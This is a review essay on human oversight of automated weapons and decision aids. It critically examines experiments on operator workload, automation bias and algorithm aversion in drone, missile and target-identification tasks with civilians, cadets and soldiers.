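Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, survey studies of one person controlling several unmanned vehicles. They report that Heath Ruff and colleagues found approval better than a veto for performance, awareness of the situation and trust when people controlled up to four simulated drones. But according to Cummings and Mitchell, this advantage appeared only in the first of the group's two studies.

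Operators can also start approving proposals out of habit. The same survey describes experiments by Robert Dunlap and colleagues in which software proposed plans, including targets, for four, six or eight armed drones. The operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. The researchers noted that operators had grown used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and that more non-targets were destroyed under the higher levels of automation. They limited their final design to four drones.

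These operators were formally in the loop and approved every mistaken attack. But an operator who misses a veto box may not have formed any view about the target. The two failures probably need different remedies. An operator who approves plans by reflex is already on the right screen, so a design that makes them look at the evidence might help. It would do little for a supervisor who is busy with another drone.

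### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Armies want each operator to handle more vehicles, and researchers have tried to calculate the limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula for ground robots:

number of vehicles = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to correct it. If a drone can go 10 minutes without attention and each intervention takes one minute, one operator can in theory manage 11 drones.

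The formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

number of vehicles = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the drones in the example wait one minute on average, the limit drops from 11 to 6. When the researchers put waiting times from their drone simulator into the formula, the predicted limit fell by up to 67%, and by 36% with a veto. The automation had taken over much of the work that produces queues, but operators still failed to notice problems.

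Estimates of how many weapons one person can supervise vary with how much the weapons do by themselves. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a limit of about twelve Tomahawks, which need only occasional redirection, and about five armed drones on a mission against air defences. They also cite an estimate of eight for munitions that search a wide area, assuming the munitions can detect targets and divide up the work without human help. Performance also depends on the pace of events. In the drone experiment, all four groups coped when little was happening, and several studies have found that people perform markedly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

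Overloaded operators reacted in different ways. One operator in the busy mission concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Ignoring half the drones was the better strategy in that simulator, where a neglected drone mostly circled. It would be a bad strategy with weapons that attack unless stopped, because the neglected ones would go on firing.

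More generally, these limits describe how many weapons a person can supervise and still complete the mission. Under the formula, a drone that promptly destroys the wrong building needs no attention unless someone has defined that mistake as a problem and the operator has noticed it. The number of weapons a person can keep from attacking civilians could be much smaller than the number they can keep on schedule.

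Veto periods can also overlap. Suppose three drones each give 30 seconds' notice of an attack, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. The operator can check all three targets if the notices arrive a minute apart, but if they arrive together, there is time for only one full check and half of another, and the third drone fires at something nobody has looked at. Cummings and Mitchell did not vary the length of the veto period, so their data cannot show how quickly intervention deteriorates as the period gets shorter.

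### What acceptance of advice measures

A more recent simulation shows how hard it can be to interpret a busy operator's actions. For *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024), Jody Gall and Christopher Stanton of Western Sydney University recruited 32 adults through a Facebook advertisement and analysed data from the 31 who finished. In a game, each player guided aircraft to a landing strip past a danger zone where enemy fire could destroy them. An artificial teammate recommended routes. The player could accept, reject or ignore a recommendation, or steer the aircraft directly.

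The game's software was built to study humans on the loop, but in this experiment players had to click on a recommendation for it to take effect, rather than veto it. Nobody fired a weapon. The experiment therefore tests how people use advice under time pressure.

Each player completed 24 rounds of up to 40 seconds. Gall and Stanton counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or switching to manual steering as no trust. They recorded 1,688 acceptances and 6,507 no-trust responses, an acceptance rate of 21%. The teammate's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 10%, so most of its advice was presumably sound. On its face, the low acceptance rate looks like large-scale algorithm aversion.

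The totals average about 11 recorded decisions per round, or one every three or four seconds. Players who didn't get to a recommendation, or who found it quicker to steer by hand, count as distrusting it. In the harder rounds, which had up to eight aircraft, the odds of acceptance were less than half those in the easy ones. That could mean that people trust a machine less when the stakes and difficulty rise, or that they had no time to read what it recommended.

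Gall and Stanton also did not report how often players followed wrong recommendations, so the study cannot show whether players relied on their teammates appropriately. Players were more accepting of teammates with human-like faces and of those with a low military rank. The result for rank is doubtful because players did not see high-ranking teammates as more like leaders than low-ranking ones.

### Remedies

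The most drastic remedy for bad recommendations is to stop giving them. After the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings and Guerlain designed the next prototype so that the computer would find every missile able to reach a new target but not rank them. This sacrificed speed, since their students had been slower without a ranking. Removing advice also reduces accuracy when the advice is good. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and leave the pilot to decide what to do.

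*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, tested whether telling people how reliable an identification aid is helps them use it appropriately. The aid sends a signal to a possible target. It reports a friend if a friendly soldier's transponder answers, and "unknown" if nothing answers. An unknown may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Twenty-four people took part in a simulated shooting task with aids of differing reliability, and half of them were told how reliable the aid was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

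Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is takes no time during an engagement, which makes disclosure attractive for weapons. However, participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it, but not with how reliable they believed it to be. A reliability figure measured in an exercise will also mislead soldiers in a village full of civilians, who all count as "unknown".

Showing the machine's reasoning has produced mixed results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado and colleagues had operators of several unmanned vehicles choose between plans proposed by software. Operators who also saw the software's reasoning and its uncertainty made better choices without taking longer. They were choosing between two plans, though, and someone with a few seconds to veto an attack may not have time to read the software's reasoning.

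Newer research is less encouraging about explanations. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025 in fields such as healthcare and public administration. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not improve their decisions. Complicated or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Getting people to check the advice for themselves seemed to help more. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that displays explaining an AI's output add complexity, which can weaken the operator's control of a weapon.

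One way to make people think for themselves is to ask for their judgement before they see the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

Asking for a first judgement seems well worth the delay when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, but it would use up all the time for a veto when a missile is seconds from a ship. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making 199 people think before relying on an AI, including asking for a decision first and making them wait for the advice. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but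 they had another drawback. People liked the most effective designs least, and soldiers who dislike a safeguard may look for ways around it.

Operators can be trained to check automated aids before they are under pressure. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but still did not check everything they needed to. The people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. This suggests that the training should make people less likely to accept false diagnoses, though the study showed its effect on checking more clearly than its effect on errors.

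None of these experiments gave participants a weapon that would fire unless they stopped it. Practice with deliberate failures seems the most likely to transfer to that situation, because it doesn't slow anything down during an attack and could teach a crew where to look. Asking users for a first judgement and showing them explanations mainly suit decision-support systems, whose users can take a minute longer.

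### From the laboratory to a crew in combat

Randomly assigning people to different displays can show that a display changes behaviour, and students are adequate subjects for some of these experiments. The Navy personnel in the missile simulator also became overloaded, so the inability to solve two complicated problems at once is not limited to undergraduates. If a design confuses rested people after two hours of training, its designers have good reason to test it further before giving it to tired people.

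Error rates in these simulators may differ from those in real operations, but it is not obvious in which direction. Nobody dies in a simulator, so participants may take less care than soldiers would. But they also know they are being watched, and the best performer in the drone experiment won $50, which may make them more careful. They had only half an hour to become bored, while a real crew may watch an empty sky for weeks. Professional training could help crews recognise a strange radar track, or it could teach them to trust a system that their superiors have declared ready for use. Most of these experiments also tested one person alone, whereas a real operator often has colleagues who may catch an error or add to the pressure to fire.

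The biggest difference is probably how often the machine goes wrong. Half of the Tomahawk students who were given a ranking got a bad one, and the drone operators had two or three cancelled targets to catch in each half-hour mission. Experimenters need frequent errors to have enough to count. If a weapon picked a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, they would need about 200,000 simulated engagements per group to collect the 200 errors calculated above. They can plant errors more often, but participants then have more reason to stay alert than a real crew does.

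## Target-identification experiments with members of the public

The experiments with missile and drone simulators rarely had more than a few dozen participants, and the software in most of them made only occasional errors. Two later experiments asked hundreds or thousands of people only whether a target was an enemy. Participants answered, received advice that was no better than chance, and could then change their answer. Nothing happened until they decided, so the results apply only indirectly to a person who can veto an attack that would otherwise go ahead.

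### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

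The robot could not process images. It contradicted the participant's first answer in half of the trials, whether or not that answer was right. Participants did not know this. The robot had told them that it was programmed to analyse such pictures but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. During the task, the researchers did not tell participants whether they or the robot had been right. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not keep everyone safe by never firing.

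The first experiment had 135 undergraduate participants, mostly young women, who received course credit. They reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their final answers were right in only 53.8% of trials where the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, run online with 423 people in the United States, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants in both experiments followed the robot about as often when deciding whether to fire or withdraw, in 61.9% of disagreements in the first and 66.7% in the second.

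The lower accuracy figures cover only the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. A press statement, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), gives final accuracy as about 50% without mentioning this. Participants almost always kept their answer in the other half, so accuracy over all 12 trials of the first experiment probably fell by about nine percentage points, half the published drop.

When the robot disagreed with them, participants still relied partly on their memory of the symbol. If their first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in the rest, the published figures for the first experiment imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The second experiment's figures are harder to reconcile. Holbrook and colleagues again found that people reversed wrong answers more readily, yet accuracy was lower than the roughly 45% that would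 have resulted from reversing right and wrong answers equally often. Both results can hold only if first answers were unusually accurate, above 75%, when the robot happened to disagree.

Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. In the first experiment, half of the participants sat across from a life-sized humanoid and half saw it projected onto a screen, with no significant difference in how often they reversed. The second compared an on-screen humanoid with a talking machine that had cameras but no face, and with the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. Participants reversed in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box. The humanoid thanked people for changing their minds and repeated its objection if they did not, which might have embarrassed some of them into agreeing, but the text box did neither and participants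 reversed almost as often.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people deferred to the robot because they thought it was competent, and were not simply conforming. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just followed a robot six times has a motive to rate it as intelligent.

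Confidence ratings taken before the robot spoke avoid this problem. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, while those who changed it had started at 49. Changing their answer did not reassure them, as their confidence afterwards was 48. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. In a real targeting cell, this added confidence could matter as much as the reversals, because an officer who feels sure has less reason to ask for another look.

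In both experiments, people who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their answer than people who had first identified enemies. Operators may therefore be more likely to call off an attack because of bad advice than to launch one. This is somewhat reassuring for people on the ground, but the participants were not soldiers under orders to find targets.

### Was it overtrust?

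The robot's advice was worthless, so the participants overtrusted it in the sense that they relied on it more than its accuracy warranted. "Overtrust" is a less fair description if it means that they trusted the robot more than they had reason to.

Participants knew that the task was hard and that their memory was unreliable. They had also been told that the robot was built for the task, and it had agreed with them in the one practice trial. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. By a simple benchmark, when two judges disagree, the answer of the more able one should be followed. Participants who believed the robot was more able should therefore have switched to its answer every time it disagreed with them, but they switched about two-thirds of the time. They deferred too little by that standard, although they gave these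 ratings after the task.

Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have inferred the robot was faulty, because it had said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half of the time. But 12 trials are too few to support that inference. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about a third of trials on average, and in six or more of 12 trials about one time in six. A participant who doubted their own memory would have expected even more disagreement. Without feedback, participants had little way to tell whether the robot or their own memory was at fault.

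Another limitation of the memory task is that it measures deference only when people cannot recheck the evidence. An analyst who doubts a machine's label can normally look at the video again, but these participants had only a photograph without its symbol. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a non-military experiment in which participants classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells while the images stayed on the screen. When the simulated AI's advice was wrong, people using it made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone on the same images. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the 35% only to 32%. So people follow bad advice that they could have checked, but much less often than Holbrook's participants did. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase, where the error rate on the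 same kind of image was 15% for warned participants and 24% for the others.

Holbrook's laboratory has since moved to virtual-reality emergencies, including fires with heat and the smell of burning. UC Merced's *How I AI*, an interview piece, reports that participants followed robots past clearly marked exits, and that in one study more than half delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. Anyone can see a marked exit, so these results would answer much of the objection about memory. However, the piece gives few numbers, and a person in a burning building may reasonably suppose that a rescue robot has information they lack. Participants also followed humanoid robots significantly more than mechanical ones, whereas the difference in the drone task was slight.

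Another gap, harder to fill from other studies, is that Holbrook and colleagues never varied how good the robot was, so they could not see whether people would have relied more on a better one. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an experiment in which an AI always recommended the opposite of a participant's first answer to a question about national populations, reports that its design also could not establish whether reliance responds to accuracy that the experimenter varies independently. Holbrook and colleagues also had no human adviser for comparison, and people who are unsure might give way just as often to a confident stranger as to a robot.

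Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military target identification. They designed it to create a sense of grave stakes, but concede that it was not especially stressful and call for tests with soldiers, police and medical staff. They also respond to the argument that engineers should simply make the AI reliable. They say this may work for narrow tasks, but when accuracy is measured by people's deaths, the record may be wrong. For example, an army that presumes everyone it kills was a combatant will record few errors, even if it has killed many civilians.

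The result matters even if the participants were reasonable, because an operator in wartime may likewise have only an assurance that someone has tested the software, and no reliable information about who was in the building. How safe it is to defer to the software then depends on whoever gave the assurance. Asking the operator to think harder might not help much. Holbrook and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, but their participants had already had unlimited time to decide and had committed themselves to an answer.

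### Aircraft identification in nine countries

A much larger experiment compared machine advice with human advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

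Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, then practised on five pictures with no time limit, finding out after each whether they were right. In each of ten test rounds, they then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features obscured. After each answer, a supposed teammate offered a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or switch.

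The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or that its testing and training were still under way. Its recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three factors produced eight conditions. In a ninth, the control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

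Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not comparable with the 58% and 67% in the robot experiments, which count only disagreements. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half of the time, so people in the aircraft task switched in at most about 46% of disagreements. That is low given that their average score when practising alone was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. They had good reason to listen to a trained adviser, but they usually kept their own answer when the adviser disagreed. This did not reduce their accuracy, because the advice was random, but they could not have known that.

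Describing the AI adviser as extensively trained raised switching by less than two percentage points, and describing human analysts that way had about the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn found that the description mattered more to people who already trusted AI and had little effect on those with below-average trust.

People's deference depended on the adviser's training as well as on whether it was a machine. They switched their answers most often for a fully trained human, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more for an AI than for a human. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a trained AI and 16% for an untrained one, but about 24% for a trained human analyst, the same rate as people who had done badly in practice. Some of what Holbrook and colleagues measured may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

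### The curve

The article's title refers to how reliance varied with people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn expected something like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved. They measured familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, and using applications they recognised as AI), then combined the three in an index. Their statistical model gave these probabilities of switching after advice from an AI:

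| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise is modest, at five percentage points on the combined index and ten on familiarity. With thousands of participants, even small differences are statistically significant. A person's background in AI poorly predicted what they did in any given round, and none of the models behind the table scored above about 0.01 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

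There is less evidence for the fall at the expert end than for the rise. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the 16% figure for knowledge is based on very few people. The 16% figure for the combined index appears to be an extrapolation, because it matches the published equation's prediction for a score of 1 and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages also decline among the better informed, so some fall is probably real, but the data do not establish that experts rely on AI less than novices do.

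A result in the article's appendix comes closer to measuring calibrated trust than how often participants switched. Among people who had done poorly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Corrections made up about half of these switches for people with little background in AI, roughly what blind switching would produce, and nearly 70% for those with the most. This supports the theory better than the curve does, because it shows that participants with the most background in AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

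Participants' knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned. People who know more about AI may also be more attentive, or better at spotting a wing tip in seven seconds, and the statistical controls for education and practice scores can remove only part of such differences. An army therefore could not count on a short AI course to move its analysts along the curve. If the theory is right, the course might even move complete beginners towards the peak.

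The harder rounds have the same weakness as the memory task. One of the three identifying features was entirely hidden in those rounds, so participants could not check the advice against the picture (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). With AI advice, they switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier rounds, which seems sensible given that they could see less. The experiment could also detect only commission errors, because participants who heard nothing from the adviser had no chance to change their answers, but omission errors are the greater worry with a weapon that fires unless stopped.

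### The public as a stand-in for operators

Horowitz and Kahn say their study was limited because it had no non-military scenario for comparison, used only one kind of task and included only members of the public. They defend studying only the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft like these, and that there was no reason to expect such personnel to do it differently from anyone else. Kahn and Horowitz later tested that assumption with cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education.

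Civilian research gives further reason for doubt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it covered and no evidence in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no knowledge or stake. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and accepting the machine's answer is quick. Holbrook's second experiment also used a paid online panel and had a higher reversal rate than the first, although the groups differed in age and setting too. Researchers nevertheless keep relying on the public. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experimenters measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay users or crowd workers.

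An expert at a familiar task can usually see when advice is wrong, and soldiers may also have more reason to resist it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. The reversal rates from the robot experiments are therefore a poor estimate of how often a trained analyst would accept a bad target. They are better evidence about an operator who cannot check a target and must rely on the software's reputation.

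## Target-identification experiments with cadets and soldiers

Three experiments have tested serving military personnel or trainee officers. At West Point, the US Army's officer academy, cadets did the aircraft task from the nine-country survey. Israeli military personnel judged strikes proposed by a replica of a real targeting system, and Australian trainee officers decided whether to shoot people shown on video. None of these groups seems to have deferred to a machine as heavily as the civilians advised by a robot that was guessing. But each experiment measured something different, and in all of them an attack required the participant's decision, so the results concern decision support, not a human's ability to veto an attack.

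### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 in a compulsory international relations course. The course director emailed 529 cadets, offered them bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and received 236 completed surveys. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to Horowitz and Kahn's survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

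The task was unchanged, and the advice was again right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues saw reasons why officers might rely on machines more than civilians do, such as pressure to decide quickly and awareness of their own limits. They also saw reasons to expect less reliance, since all West Point cadets study military technology and receive some instruction in AI. Either way, they predicted that cadets would be less likely than civilians to reject good advice.

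Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for a careful viewer to identify the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% and civilians in 45.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians but about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

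### What the West Point percentages count

The figures for aversion are questionable because their totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But their percentages are shares of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, which is roughly how many easy rounds had AI advice of any kind. (Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 and 1,560.)

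If so, most of the cadets' apparent aversion to the advice was agreement with it. The advice would have been correct in about half of their 516 rounds, or 258. In practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, and at that rate their first answer would have been wrong in only about 60 of the 258. Yet the researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice. In at least about 170 of those, the cadet must already have been right, received matching advice, and kept the answer.

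Real rejections would then make up at most 12% of the cadets' rounds. Civilians got 52% right during practice, so their upper limit is about 24%. Both limits assume that people did as well in the timed rounds as they did during practice. The limits leave open whether cadets accepted good advice more readily than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted. They also cast doubt on the finding that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

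The result for automation bias is more solid, and correcting for the same problem widens the gap between cadets and civilians. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated the probability of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These figures are about double the raw ones, mainly because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. Even in those rounds, the advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. By the same arithmetic as before, cadets started with the right answer in about 200 of these rounds and gave it up in 20 (10%), while civilians started with it in about 410 and gave it up in 143 (35%).

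The comparison therefore includes only 20 mistakes by cadets, which is enough to show a difference but too few to estimate its size precisely. In the published regression, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 61% lower than the civilians', with a margin of error from 19% to 81%.

The article also gives two sets of figures for how often people switched after any advice. In the text, cadets switched 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%, but the tables give 14% and 23%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The text figures may be about half as large because they count only switches made after wrong advice. In both sets, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than civilians.

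### Why the cadets followed less wrong advice

Cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, who scored 52% during practice, barely above guessing. Some civilians may have misunderstood the instructions or hardly tried. Someone who clicks at random will sometimes follow wrong advice by chance, which looks the same in the data as trusting the machine.

Whether a person should defer to the AI also depends on their own skill. Under the simple benchmark, a cadet who is right 77% of the time should switch only if the AI is right more often than that, whereas a civilian who is practically guessing should listen to almost any trained adviser. Civilians also had a higher opinion of AI's accuracy than cadets did. Among civilians, those who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were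 ahead by 7 points. Both groups may have acted reasonably given their beliefs.

Kahn and colleagues included practice scores in their regression. The scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. This is weak evidence against skill as the explanation. With only five practice pictures, luck affects the score a good deal. The regression also seems to include rounds in which the wrong advice agreed with a wrong first answer. Skilled participants are right more often at first, which gives wrong advice more chances to mislead them, but they are probably also more confident and less likely to switch. These two effects could cancel out.

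West Point's teaching on AI is another possible cause. Cadets scored higher than civilians on every measure of AI background, and 14% answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% in the original nine-country survey. But in the same regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so if the teaching helped, it did so in a way the index did not measure. West Point also selects its students, so they may have been more careful than other people their age before they arrived. Comparing new cadets with graduating ones would begin to separate the effects of selection and training.

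Timing also complicates the comparison, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point is sound but covers only half of the experiment, as the other half depends on how far people trust an AI. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three years. In addition, 72% of the cadets were male, compared with 43% of the civilians, who came from nine countries.

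The best evidence that cadets calibrated their trust is how they reacted to descriptions of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training (the lower figures, from the text). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made almost no difference to them. The matched civilians barely reacted to either distinction.

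An army would want its officers to respond to true evidence of testing. In this experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were no more accurate than chance, and the cadets knew of a difference between them only from what the researchers said. A commander who declared an untested system ready for use could presumably influence them in the same way. The experiment also did not show how cadets would respond to a reliable AI. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and its errors had been independent of theirs, a cadet with 77% accuracy who never switched would have been wrong in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements.

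### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The Israeli experiments tested a decision closer to an attack. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a recreation of the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan for participants to assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer the analysts because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its mistakes.

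Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

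Shereshevsky gives no figure for the gap. If each experiment had split about 1,000 people into two equal groups and asked each person for one decision, a gap of about six percentage points would have been statistically significant. A gap that small would interest psychologists but might hardly change how many strikes an army carries out.

He also writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. That is fair if automation bias means favouring a machine over a person. But it usually means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and a comparison with human analysts cannot by itself show whether officers do that. Suppose 50 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 80 when a human analyst proposes them and 70 when an AI does. The officers are warier of the AI, but they still wrongly approve at least 20 of its strikes.

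The term "algorithm aversion" is open to the same objection, because it implies that following the machine would have given better results. An officer may have good reason to prefer a colleague's report to an unexplained recommendation, particularly when an error could kill many civilians. Decisions that could cause more harm should require stronger evidence, so the larger gap in the high-harm scenarios might reflect sound judgement. To test this, an experimenter would need scenarios with known right answers, including some in which the AI is right and the human analyst is wrong.

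It is also unclear how much the explanations helped. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), which reprints the article's abstract, described the second experiment as adding three points of source data to the strike scenarios. If the evidence for explanations comes from comparing the two experiments, differences between their participants could account for some of the apparent benefit. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. But officers who can see an AI's sources may approve more of its good recommendations, more of its bad ones, or both. In civilian research, explanations have often made AI advice more acceptable without improving people's decisions.

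According to the same reader, approval was also higher among men, political conservatives, and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If so, software that makes identical recommendations to two units could lead to more attacks in an angry unit than in a calm one.

A lower approval rate for AI targets would not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the greater danger is the number of targets the software can produce. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year while an AI system finds 50 a day. Officers who rejected 90% of the AI's targets would still authorise about 1,800 attacks a year. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and the experiments did not test it.

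### Australian trainees at a remote gun

Australian researchers tested simpler software, which labels objects on a screen but does not recommend an attack. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a course in military ethics.

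Each trainee played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint who operated a gun by remote control to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked if they wanted to shoot. Under their orders, they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they learned in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

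The researchers had filmed the clips with volunteers in two settings. In the first, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In the second, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Each version came with correct labels, false labels or none. The labels imitated the output of Athena AI, a commercial system that draws boxes around objects and names them. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person posed a real threat, and holding fire as correct if not.

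Dobos and colleagues tested whether, and how much, the labels influenced the trainees' decisions. Neither correct nor false labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly. Optimists about military AI think such labels will prevent mistakes. Pessimists fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care and eventually lose the ability to make moral decisions without it, a loss philosophers call moral deskilling. Both camps assume that soldiers will pay attention to the labels.

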